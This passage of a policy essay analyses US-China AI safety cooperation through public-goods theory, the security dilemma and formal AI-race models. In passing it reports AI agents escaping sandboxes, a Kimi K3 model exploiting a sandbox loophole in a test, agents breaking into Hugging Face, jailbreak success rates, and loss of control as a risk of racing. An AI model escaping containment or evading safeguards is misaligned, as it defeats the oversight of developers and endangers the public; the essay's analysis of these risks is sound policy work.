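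| Testing before release | Weakest link | The untested model is the one likely to surprise people |
| Shared incident data | Sum | Each report adds a case to learn from |
| Published safety method | Best shot | Everybody can copy the best one |

Containment is close to a weakest-link good, but not strictly one. If American developers contain their agents and Chinese developers don't, the world still avoids escapes by American agents, whereas a strict minimum would count the American effort as worthless. Containment arguably belongs in this row because good containment in one country can't compensate for bad containment in another. For example, a well-built sandbox in California can't prevent an escaped Chinese agent from shutting down a hospital.

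For weight theft and misuse, the weakest link is the least protected model among those worth stealing or misusing. An unguarded model that can't help anyone make a nerve agent adds little risk. While one country's models are clearly ahead, its safeguards matter most, and the other country's safeguards become more important as its models catch up.

Incident data come closest to a plain sum. If American developers report twenty accidents and Chinese developers report ten, investigators have thirty to search for a pattern. The sum is only approximate, because the tenth report of the same bug adds little and the first report of a new kind of failure may be more useful than all the rest. Each state would also like to read the other's reports without publishing its own embarrassing accidents, which is the temptation shown in the first table.

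A published safety method is a best-shot public good because developers need only the best version, and a second team that rediscovers it adds almost nothing. Sharing the cost could keep each country from waiting for the other to do the research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international Safety Project that would pool computing power, engineers and access to models, and publish its safety findings. The best method also has to reach the people who need it. In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) ask whether such research suits the other country's needs, whether that country can get it, and whether it has the capacity to use it. A filter that runs on the developer's own servers, however good, fails the first test for a company that publishes its model weights.

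Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety in much the same way, but they treat common standards for assessing models as an aggregate effort, like phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. If many do, the country with the lightest rules largely determines the standard, and the aggregate effort starts to behave like a weakest-link good.

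### Why a careful state may help a careless one

Suppose a careful state has a 2% chance of a serious AI accident in any year and a careless state has a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. Halving the careful state's risk raises it to 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. Halving the careless state's risk raises it to 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%, an improvement more than five times as large.

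Even if the careful state eliminated its own risk, the chance of a year without an accident would be only 90%, because the careless state's risk would remain. That maximum falls over longer periods. Over ten years, the chance of no accident is 28.5% if nothing changes, 31.5% if the careful state halves its own risk, and 48.9% if the careless state halves its risk. The careful state may therefore reduce risk more by spending its next safety dollar in the careless state than at home.

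Over a single year, though, small risks nearly add. Risks of 2% and 10% combine to 11.8%, just under their sum of 12%. So part of the case for helping is that the careless state has more risk to remove, and probably cheaper ways to remove it. In their model of foreign aid, Jayaraman and Kanbur compare a donor's two options, contributing to a shared good itself or giving money to the other country. If contributions add and both countries are equally efficient, the gift changes nothing, because the recipient raises its contribution by exactly as much as the donor cuts its own. If the recipient can produce the good more cheaply, the donor does better to give. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift can leave both countries better off, while under the best-shot rule a selfish donor gives nothing and produces the good itself. They give the example of infectious disease, where a rich country should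 develop the vaccine at home but help poor countries carry out vaccination.

Because China is a rival, the United States could more realistically help it with warnings or tools than with money. In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, published a demonstration in which researchers used AI tools to build an attack that took over a WeChat account in seconds. Tencent, which owns WeChat, quickly fixed the flaws after Calif disclosed them, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. More than a billion people use WeChat, and the warning cost the United States almost nothing. However, it protected a possible victim of AI and did nothing to contain a frontier model, which would be harder for a rival to help with. A closer precedent is the Soviet-American work on nuclear safety discussed in *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024).

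It isn't obvious which of the two states is more careless. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American developers' agents, partly because those agents are more capable and partly because the companies disclosed what happened. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough yet to face the same type of risk. But Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a security test. For some of these risks, the United States may be the one receiving help from China.

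### Where the argument weakens

The two risks may not be independent. Developers in both countries use similar training methods and some of the same software, so one hidden flaw could cause accidents in both. In the extreme case, the careful state has an accident only in years when the careless state has one too. The chance of a year without an accident is then 90%. Halving the smaller risk does not change that figure, while halving the larger raises it to 95%. Containment is then a perfect weakest-link good, which strengthens the case for helping the careless state. But the overlap also raises the chance of accidents in both countries in the same year from 0.2% to 2%, and neither could then do much to help the other. Help can also create a shared flaw. If both countries adopt the same containment tool, an agent that learns to defeat it in one country can defeat it in the other.

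Open weights are a more serious difficulty because they turn two links into many. Suppose fifty organisations download a capable model and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance that none of them has one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, and including the two states lowers it to 53.4%. Halving the careless state's risk now raises that chance by 3 percentage points instead of 4.9. Varian finds that when contributors differ in their costs, a weakest-link system gets less reliable as it grows, since a larger group is likely to include somebody worse. A system in which efforts add gets more reliable as it grows, and open models have some of that benefit because more people can look for their flaws. Finding flaws helps if the developer can still repair the model, but helps much less with copies that others have already downloaded.

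Regulating only the people who download and adapt a model is also not enough. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no rule, while suitable standards on both the company and the specialist can improve safety and performance together. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to cover the decision to publish weights as well as what people do with them.

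Help can also change how the careless state behaves. If better containment halves the risk of each large experiment, its government or companies may run more of them. If the risk falls from 10% to 5%, two independent experiments have a 90.25% chance of ending without an accident, almost the same as the 90% chance for one experiment at the old risk. Running twice as many experiments would therefore cancel nearly all of the gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes conditions in which a state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up, and help that speeds its progress might remove that restraint. Providing computing power is especially prone to this problem because the recipient can use the same chips to build stronger models, a moral hazard that *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies. Some help can still be wise. A fix for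 a known flaw in WeChat is unlikely to speed up anybody's training run, though a better method for supervising agents might.

### A pathogen or a missile

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that commentators were wrong to judge the September summit against the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis. A handful of states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under chains of command, and he thinks most AI risk is not confined in this way. He cites OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February to a majority in September, and they handle about two-thirds of the traffic from what OpenRouter calls the Global South. Yang would have preferred an early-warning system to a channel that, by several accounts, is for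 now just a line between Bessent and He.

The comparison with disease suits models that have already spread. An open-weight model on a server in a third country is a link that neither Bessent nor He controls, much as the richest health ministries could not reach the last smallpox patients themselves. Aoki and Morduch (2003), in *The Strategy of Global Public Goods*, used the SARS outbreak in China to show how aid abroad can bring benefits at home. The same argument supports helping the state that is careless about AI safety. The comparison also suits incident reports, because doctors detect an epidemic by adding up cases from many places.

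Before release, however, a frontier model is more like the missile. It sits in a few large data centres, a government can phone its developer's chief executive, and only a few organisations can build one. A hotline between two senior officials could help if an agent escapes from one of those data centres, provided that someone with technical knowledge is on the call at each end. Yang accepts that the hotline fits part of the problem. That part includes training and testing, where some of the worst accidents could begin.

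The comparison with disease also makes cooperation on AI look easier than it is. Both governments want more powerful AI, whereas no health ministry wanted more smallpox. Countries could stop paying for smallpox vaccination once the virus was gone, but containment has to continue for as long as anybody trains dangerous models. The second payoff table also leaves out anything a state might gain by getting ahead. If a state that skipped the effort while the other side made it also gained a lead worth more than 2, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would no longer be enough to secure cooperation.

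## The security dilemma and racing

A state may want to lead in AI because a lead is useful, or because it fears what a rival would do with one. Fear alone can start a race, even between two states that would both rather not race. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, by which he meant only that groups live side by side with no authority above them. Even if no group wants conquest, each worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

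Herz's account does not explain why states, which have always lived in anarchy, race only some of the time. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked what makes the dilemma severe or mild. He observes that bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but few military precautions are so harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its imports. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, but that a British naval victory would bring Britain no closer to taking Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often forgot that their own fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

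### How the spiral works

Suppose the United States can't tell whether China would ever order a cyberattack on American power stations. Even if it trusted China's current leaders, it would have to worry about future ones, because no government can bind its successors. So, as a defense, it pays a laboratory to train a model that finds flaws in the stations' software, which engineers then fix.

Chinese power stations use some of the same software. Beijing sees a model that could find a way into its own grid, controlled by a government whose intentions it can't read either. It treats the model as a threat and rushes a similar one through testing. Washington knows that its own programme was defensive, so it sees no innocent reason for China's and expands its own. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the usual result as a tightening spiral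 of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

Much of the damage comes from the misreading in the last step. Jervis thinks states underestimate how much they threaten others, and so mistake a frightened response for an aggressive one. Planners can also overlook the option of restraint. In a 1903 memorandum, British army planners considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. If both did, they wrote, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. They still favoured building, and they never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

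According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. States that could survive such a mistake can wait for better evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of small wars on the Continent, while Austria had strong neighbours on every side and felt it had to react to all of them. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, and supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The case for racing in AI also depends on a judgement about how much harm a state would suffer if it came second.

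### Jervis's two variables

Jervis's first variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when taking territory is easier than holding it. This balance affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to respond to its rival. Suppose one state spends 100 on forces that could attack. If defence has the advantage, its rival might restore its own security by spending 50. The first state might then need only another 25, and if the responses kept halving, combined spending would never pass 200. If offence has the advantage, each response might have to be 50% larger than the last, rising from 100 to 150 to 225 and on without limit. The balance also determines whether a state benefits from striking first in a crisis.

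Beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European leaders that attackers win, so in 1914 each side thought it had to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

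The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys, and peaceful states can agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis accepts that many cases are unclear, but he doesn't go as far as the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. But a fixed fort can't occupy territory, and heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that plans to break through forts.

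Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | 2. The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | 3. No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | 4. Doubly stable |

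Europe's leaders before 1914 saw their situation as close to the first world. Jervis thinks most of history resembles the second, because attacking has usually been harder than defending, but the same armies could do both.

### Where frontier AI fits

In today's models, offence and defence look much alike. An agent that finds a flaw in a bank's software can report it or exploit it, and the difference may be one line of instructions. A foreign observer who saw the data centre, or even the weights, could not tell which use the owner intended. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable in *The Manhattan Trap*. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the first or second world, depending on whether it favours attackers.

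Nobody knows with much confidence whether AI favors attackers or defenders, and the answer probably depends on the threat. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them, but a defender who gets a new model a few weeks early can find and fix many flaws before an attacker has it. Defense looks harder in biology, since a new virus may spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. The balance may also shift whenever a better model appears or its weights become public.

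Jervis asked whether a state gains by striking first, and the rough equivalent in AI is whether it gains by finishing first. A cautious state takes a serious risk by waiting if a lead of a few months can become permanent, but loses little if rivals can copy each advance within months. As in 1914, leaders will act on their beliefs about the advantage of going first.

Some safety protocols avoid the security dilemma because they protect one country without threatening the other. A better sandbox for testing American AI agents, for example, gives the United States no new means of attacking China. Stronger protection of model weights is less reassuring to a rival, because the secrecy that helps prevent theft also hides what a laboratory has built.

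A project to build superintelligence, in the older sense of a superhuman system, might belong in the table's third world instead. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to stand out from ordinary AI development because it would need the very largest data centres, although they note that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. If they are right, other states could see that a state had refrained from such a project. But Katzke and Futerman are distinguishing superintelligence from civilian AI, whereas Jervis's variable is whether attack can be distinguished from defence. A state could recognise a rival's project without knowing which of the two it was for. The third world fits only if both states accept that neither needs a superintelligence for protection unless the other has one.

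### Fear or ambition

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of conflict that lead to opposite policies. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, so threats make the other side more frightened and hostile, and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for signs of weakness, so reassurance invites exploitation and firmness keeps the peace. People usually cite the outbreak of war in 1914 to show the danger of ignoring the spiral model, and the Munich agreement of 1938 to show the danger of ignoring the deterrence model.

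A government therefore needs to know what kind of rival it faces, but an arms programme is ambiguous evidence. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain, rightly suspicious, replied that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Japan's delegates had reasoned similarly at the London naval conference of 1930. Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which would allow it only 60%, and the delegates concluded that the Americans wanted to keep the ability to attack. Their inference is harder to judge, because American naval officers agreed that the ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

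Randall Schweller objected that theories of this kind pay too little attention to ambition. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he sought to bring revisionist states, which want to change the existing order to their own advantage, back into the theory. In 1996 he extended the argument to the security dilemma itself, arguing that if every state wanted only to be safe, none would have much reason to feel threatened. On his account, fear makes sense because some states are aggressive, and those that arm against them are responding to a real danger rather than a misunderstanding. If he is right about a particular rivalry, better communication will do little to end it.

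Charles Glaser replied that a state can be afraid merely because it is unsure whether it faces an aggressor. He also thought that states can reduce this uncertainty with costly signals, which are actions that a peaceful state would be willing to take and an aggressive one wouldn't. Suppose being trusted is worth 3 to either kind of state, and a peaceful state loses 1 by giving up a weapon suited to attack, while an aggressive state loses 5. Only the peaceful state gives up the weapon, so rivals can tell the two apart. A speech about peaceful intentions is much less informative because either kind of state loses almost nothing by making one.

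Jervis's variables affect whether such a signal is available. If offence has a large enough advantage, the peaceful state might lose 4 by disarming instead of 1. It would then keep the weapon too, so its rivals would learn nothing. If offence and defence look alike, a rival may not recognise the restraint. Costly signals are therefore probably hardest to send in the first world, where states need them most. Schweller's objection therefore still has some force for AI. A state could delay a powerful model to complete its safety tests, which would be expensive, but a suspicious rival might assume that the model wasn't ready.

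### A model of racing

The spiral explains why two states might race but not how much safety they would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

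A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The spread of capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

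In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The *n* teams are therefore in identical positions, so in the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
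- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses the lesser of 1 and μ/(*ne*).

With μ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, *s* = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and the risk disappears. Five teams at full enmity would each choose *s* = 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. No team wants this outcome, but each lowers its safety because the others have the same reason to lower theirs.

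Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. As a security dilemma escalates, each side finds the other's success more frightening. This raises enmity, *e* in the model, which leads both sides to take fewer precautions. However, the model takes enmity as given and known to everyone, so it can't explain how the two sides came to fear each other or whether they were right to.

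### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then consider the case where each team knows only its own capability. With two teams at full enmity and μ = 1, a team of capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/2, so weak teams take the greatest risks. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by making its few wins more dangerous.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams (Δ in the paper). The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. Conceding is also worth 0.3, or 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), so the second team has no reason to fight. If the gap were smaller,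 the second team would be tempted to overtake, and the leader would have to lower its safety to stay ahead.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 3, full enmity | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance of the teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than secrecy or openness. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the race. In the last row of the table, where skill matters a great deal, secrecy halves the danger. Under secrecy, a win is dangerous only if both teams are weak, because otherwise the stronger team wins with a comfortable level of safety. When capabilities are public, a win is dangerous if the teams are merely close in capability.

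In this model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states. It adds a number *m*, called decisiveness, for how reliably a higher score wins. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to determine the winner.

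Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that a race in which states know nothing about capabilities is at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. But public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was safer until the decisiveness parameter *m* reached 6. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, and when luck matters enough, this benefit outweighs the danger of states learning that they are close.

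In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. The boast had hastened the build-up it was meant to discourage. The Soviet lead in satellites, by contrast, was real and visible to everyone. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases support the claim that beliefs about a rival's progress influence how fast states move, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a country that builds many missiles is not necessarily careless with them.

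For the United States and China, the comparison between secrecy and openness matters more than the case of complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues defended that case in 2013 by arguing that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their AI models constantly and have a much better idea of where they stand. Neither paper gives a general reason to keep safety information secret, because the information in their formal models is about capability. A report of how an agent escaped from a sandbox may help a rival contain its own agents without revealing who is ahead. Results from tests of dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, since a government may learn from them that its rival has nearly caught up.

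### What the results assume

In both models, each unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit. This is plausible for an extra month of testing before release, but less so for research that makes agents more reliable, because a laboratory can use more reliable agents to work faster. If some safety work saves at least as much time as it takes, a race needn't reduce it.

The models also have a single finish line and a prize for crossing it first. If AI improves gradually and rivals keep up by copying, no single moment decides the race, and teams have less reason to neglect safety to get ahead. Each team in the models also chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others later or make an agreement with them. Real governments can respond to each other for years, and fear of retaliation may keep them more careful than the models predict.

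Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster, which seems wrong for frontier AI because an agent can also escape from the second-best laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's safety matters too. When it counts as much as the winner's, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, given no information, μ = 1, full enmity and certainty that the highest score wins. They explain this as a public-good effect, because a state's precautions now also benefit the rival it is trying to beat. The temptation to free-ride and the pressure to race can therefore reinforce each other.

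The effect of the gap between rivals also depends on how modellers set up the race. In the public-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger gap always makes the race safer or leaves it equally safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues used a model that unfolds over time and found that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A US lead over China could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile the two countries are. The models help show whether a factor raises or lowers risk, but their percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the United States and China.

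### Why winning might be a trap

Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as the only bad thing that can happen to a winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning a race to superintelligence would be dangerous in several ways, and that two rational states should therefore prefer not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

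The first danger is war. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, so a rival that saw one coming might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and doubt them all. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide the project, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but then the two countries would be so close that neither would have time for safety. China could also shrink the American lead by stealing the project's results, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them.

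*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a more immediate path to war, in which a race worsens existing tensions and makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting. There is little evidence that a rival would deliberately attack data centres. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly used military force, but the players didn't face nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack, perhaps a cyberattack, might still seem less dangerous to a rival than letting the project finish.

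The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, since other states would otherwise keep up, and that such speed leaves little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is political, because whoever controlled the system could overpower domestic opponents as well as foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

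Danger alone doesn't stop a race, because each state's restraint also depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one despite the 10% risk. It would hold back only if it thought China was more than 90% likely to hold back too.

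Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore does better by holding back too. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even weak trust would be enough, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification needn't be perfect.

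That optimistic conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The crucial premise is therefore that winning is so dangerous to the winner that even a state sure of coming first would prefer that nobody raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

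The premise that states prefer mutual restraint to racing alone is more plausible for the cautious states that Katzke and Futerman assume than for the ambitious ones that worried Schweller. If a winner has an 80% chance of surviving each of the three dangers, it has about a 51% chance of surviving them all. With success worth 12 and failure 0, racing alone is worth about 6, clearly less than mutual restraint at 10. But if a state values dominance at 20, racing alone is worth slightly more than 10, and the state will race. A government that considers loss of control unlikely would also place a higher value on racing. The third danger threatens a country's institutions but not necessarily the leader who expects to control the system, so it may not deter the person making the decision.

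The argument also covers only part of frontier AI. Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are widespread and hard to separate. A lead in today's models brings revenue and intelligence without the same danger to the country that holds it. The two states could therefore be in a stag hunt over whether to build superintelligence and a prisoner's dilemma over the models that come before it.

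## Whether the dilemma describes the United States and China

Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each wants from AI. Reassurance could slow both down if they are racing mainly out of fear, but not if one of them wants the lead for its own sake. If the pace comes mostly from companies competing for customers, neither government can slow it much by reassuring the other.

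### Fear, ambition or commerce

All three motives could lead a country to build the same data centre, but they should produce different behaviour when the rival's position changes. A frightened government would slow down if it could see its rival slowing, and it would accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the rival that it could verify. An ambitious government would speed up when its rival slowed. If the motive were commercial, companies would sell to the rival country whenever the price was high enough, and their pace would depend more on revenue than on foreign military activity.

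The clearest test would be for one country to pause visibly and force the other to respond, but neither has done so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. But Amodei also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers to keep the United States ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Beijing's hostile reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer for both countries to slow down.

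The chip trade is more informative. Washington lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an AI-assisted compilation of press reports. This policy fits a government that wants both the revenue and the lead better than one that sees Chinese AI as a mortal danger.

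US Treasury Secretary Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips because it is building its own. A buyer who cared only about price and speed would probably have ordered more. China may fear depending on a supplier who might cut off deliveries, but it may also want to own the whole industry.

Speeches are less useful, because leaders choose their words for an audience. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins!", which could express either fear or ambition. Neither country is a single player, although the game tables assume so. Bessent complained publicly in November that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. American chip policy may at times reflect which department won an argument more than what the country fears.

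### Whether talk of a race creates the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race is partly a product of talk about it. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete, but he doubts the common American claim that the Chinese state is racing for a decisive advantage through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. American companies and politicians use that claim to argue against regulation. If enough officials believe it, they may take steps that push Beijing into such a race. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing.

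China's economic plans give him some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, medicine and public services. One target is for adoption of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027. A government that expected a single superhuman system to decide the outcome would have less reason to care how many factories used agents, although widespread use also funds frontier research.

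Experts in the two countries have agreed more than talk of an AI race implies. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), by Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders. It found some leaders in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The evidence was limited to public statements, made when models were much weaker. In 2026, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

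By 2026 each side had reason to fear the other's models and not just its rhetoric, which is a problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's position. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to Chinese critical infrastructure, Outlook India reports. Bessent says that attackers are using Chinese models. These models would still be able to find flaws in a power station's software even if politicians stopped talking about a "race".

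A defender of the position can reply that weapons alarm people more when they think the owner is hostile, which is why Britain does not worry much about French nuclear missiles. Talk of a race can still make a worrying tool look like a threat, so changing the talk would do some good. But even on this view, friendlier language isn't enough. Beijing would want to be less exposed to the models themselves, for example by getting early warning of the flaws the models find.

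### Whether an American lead is the best protection

The Trump administration takes nearly the opposite view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, entitled *Winning the Race*, treats "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. It also addresses safety by recommending research on controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for security risks. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

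Two claims support this position. The first is that the country with the best models can find and fix flaws in its own networks before an attacker exploits them, and the second is that American developers are more careful. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a copy of an article in Foreign Affairs, cites US government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, methods of getting round a model's safeguards, produced harmful responses from R1-0528 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. Those differences are large, but R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and represents only one Chinese company, and the government that ran the tests is China's competitor.

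A lead does not, however, protect anyone from the leader's own accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on models from one of the leading American laboratories, and containment gets harder as models get more capable. The lead also looks threatening to China, as Chen's article shows, which gives China a reason to work harder to end it.

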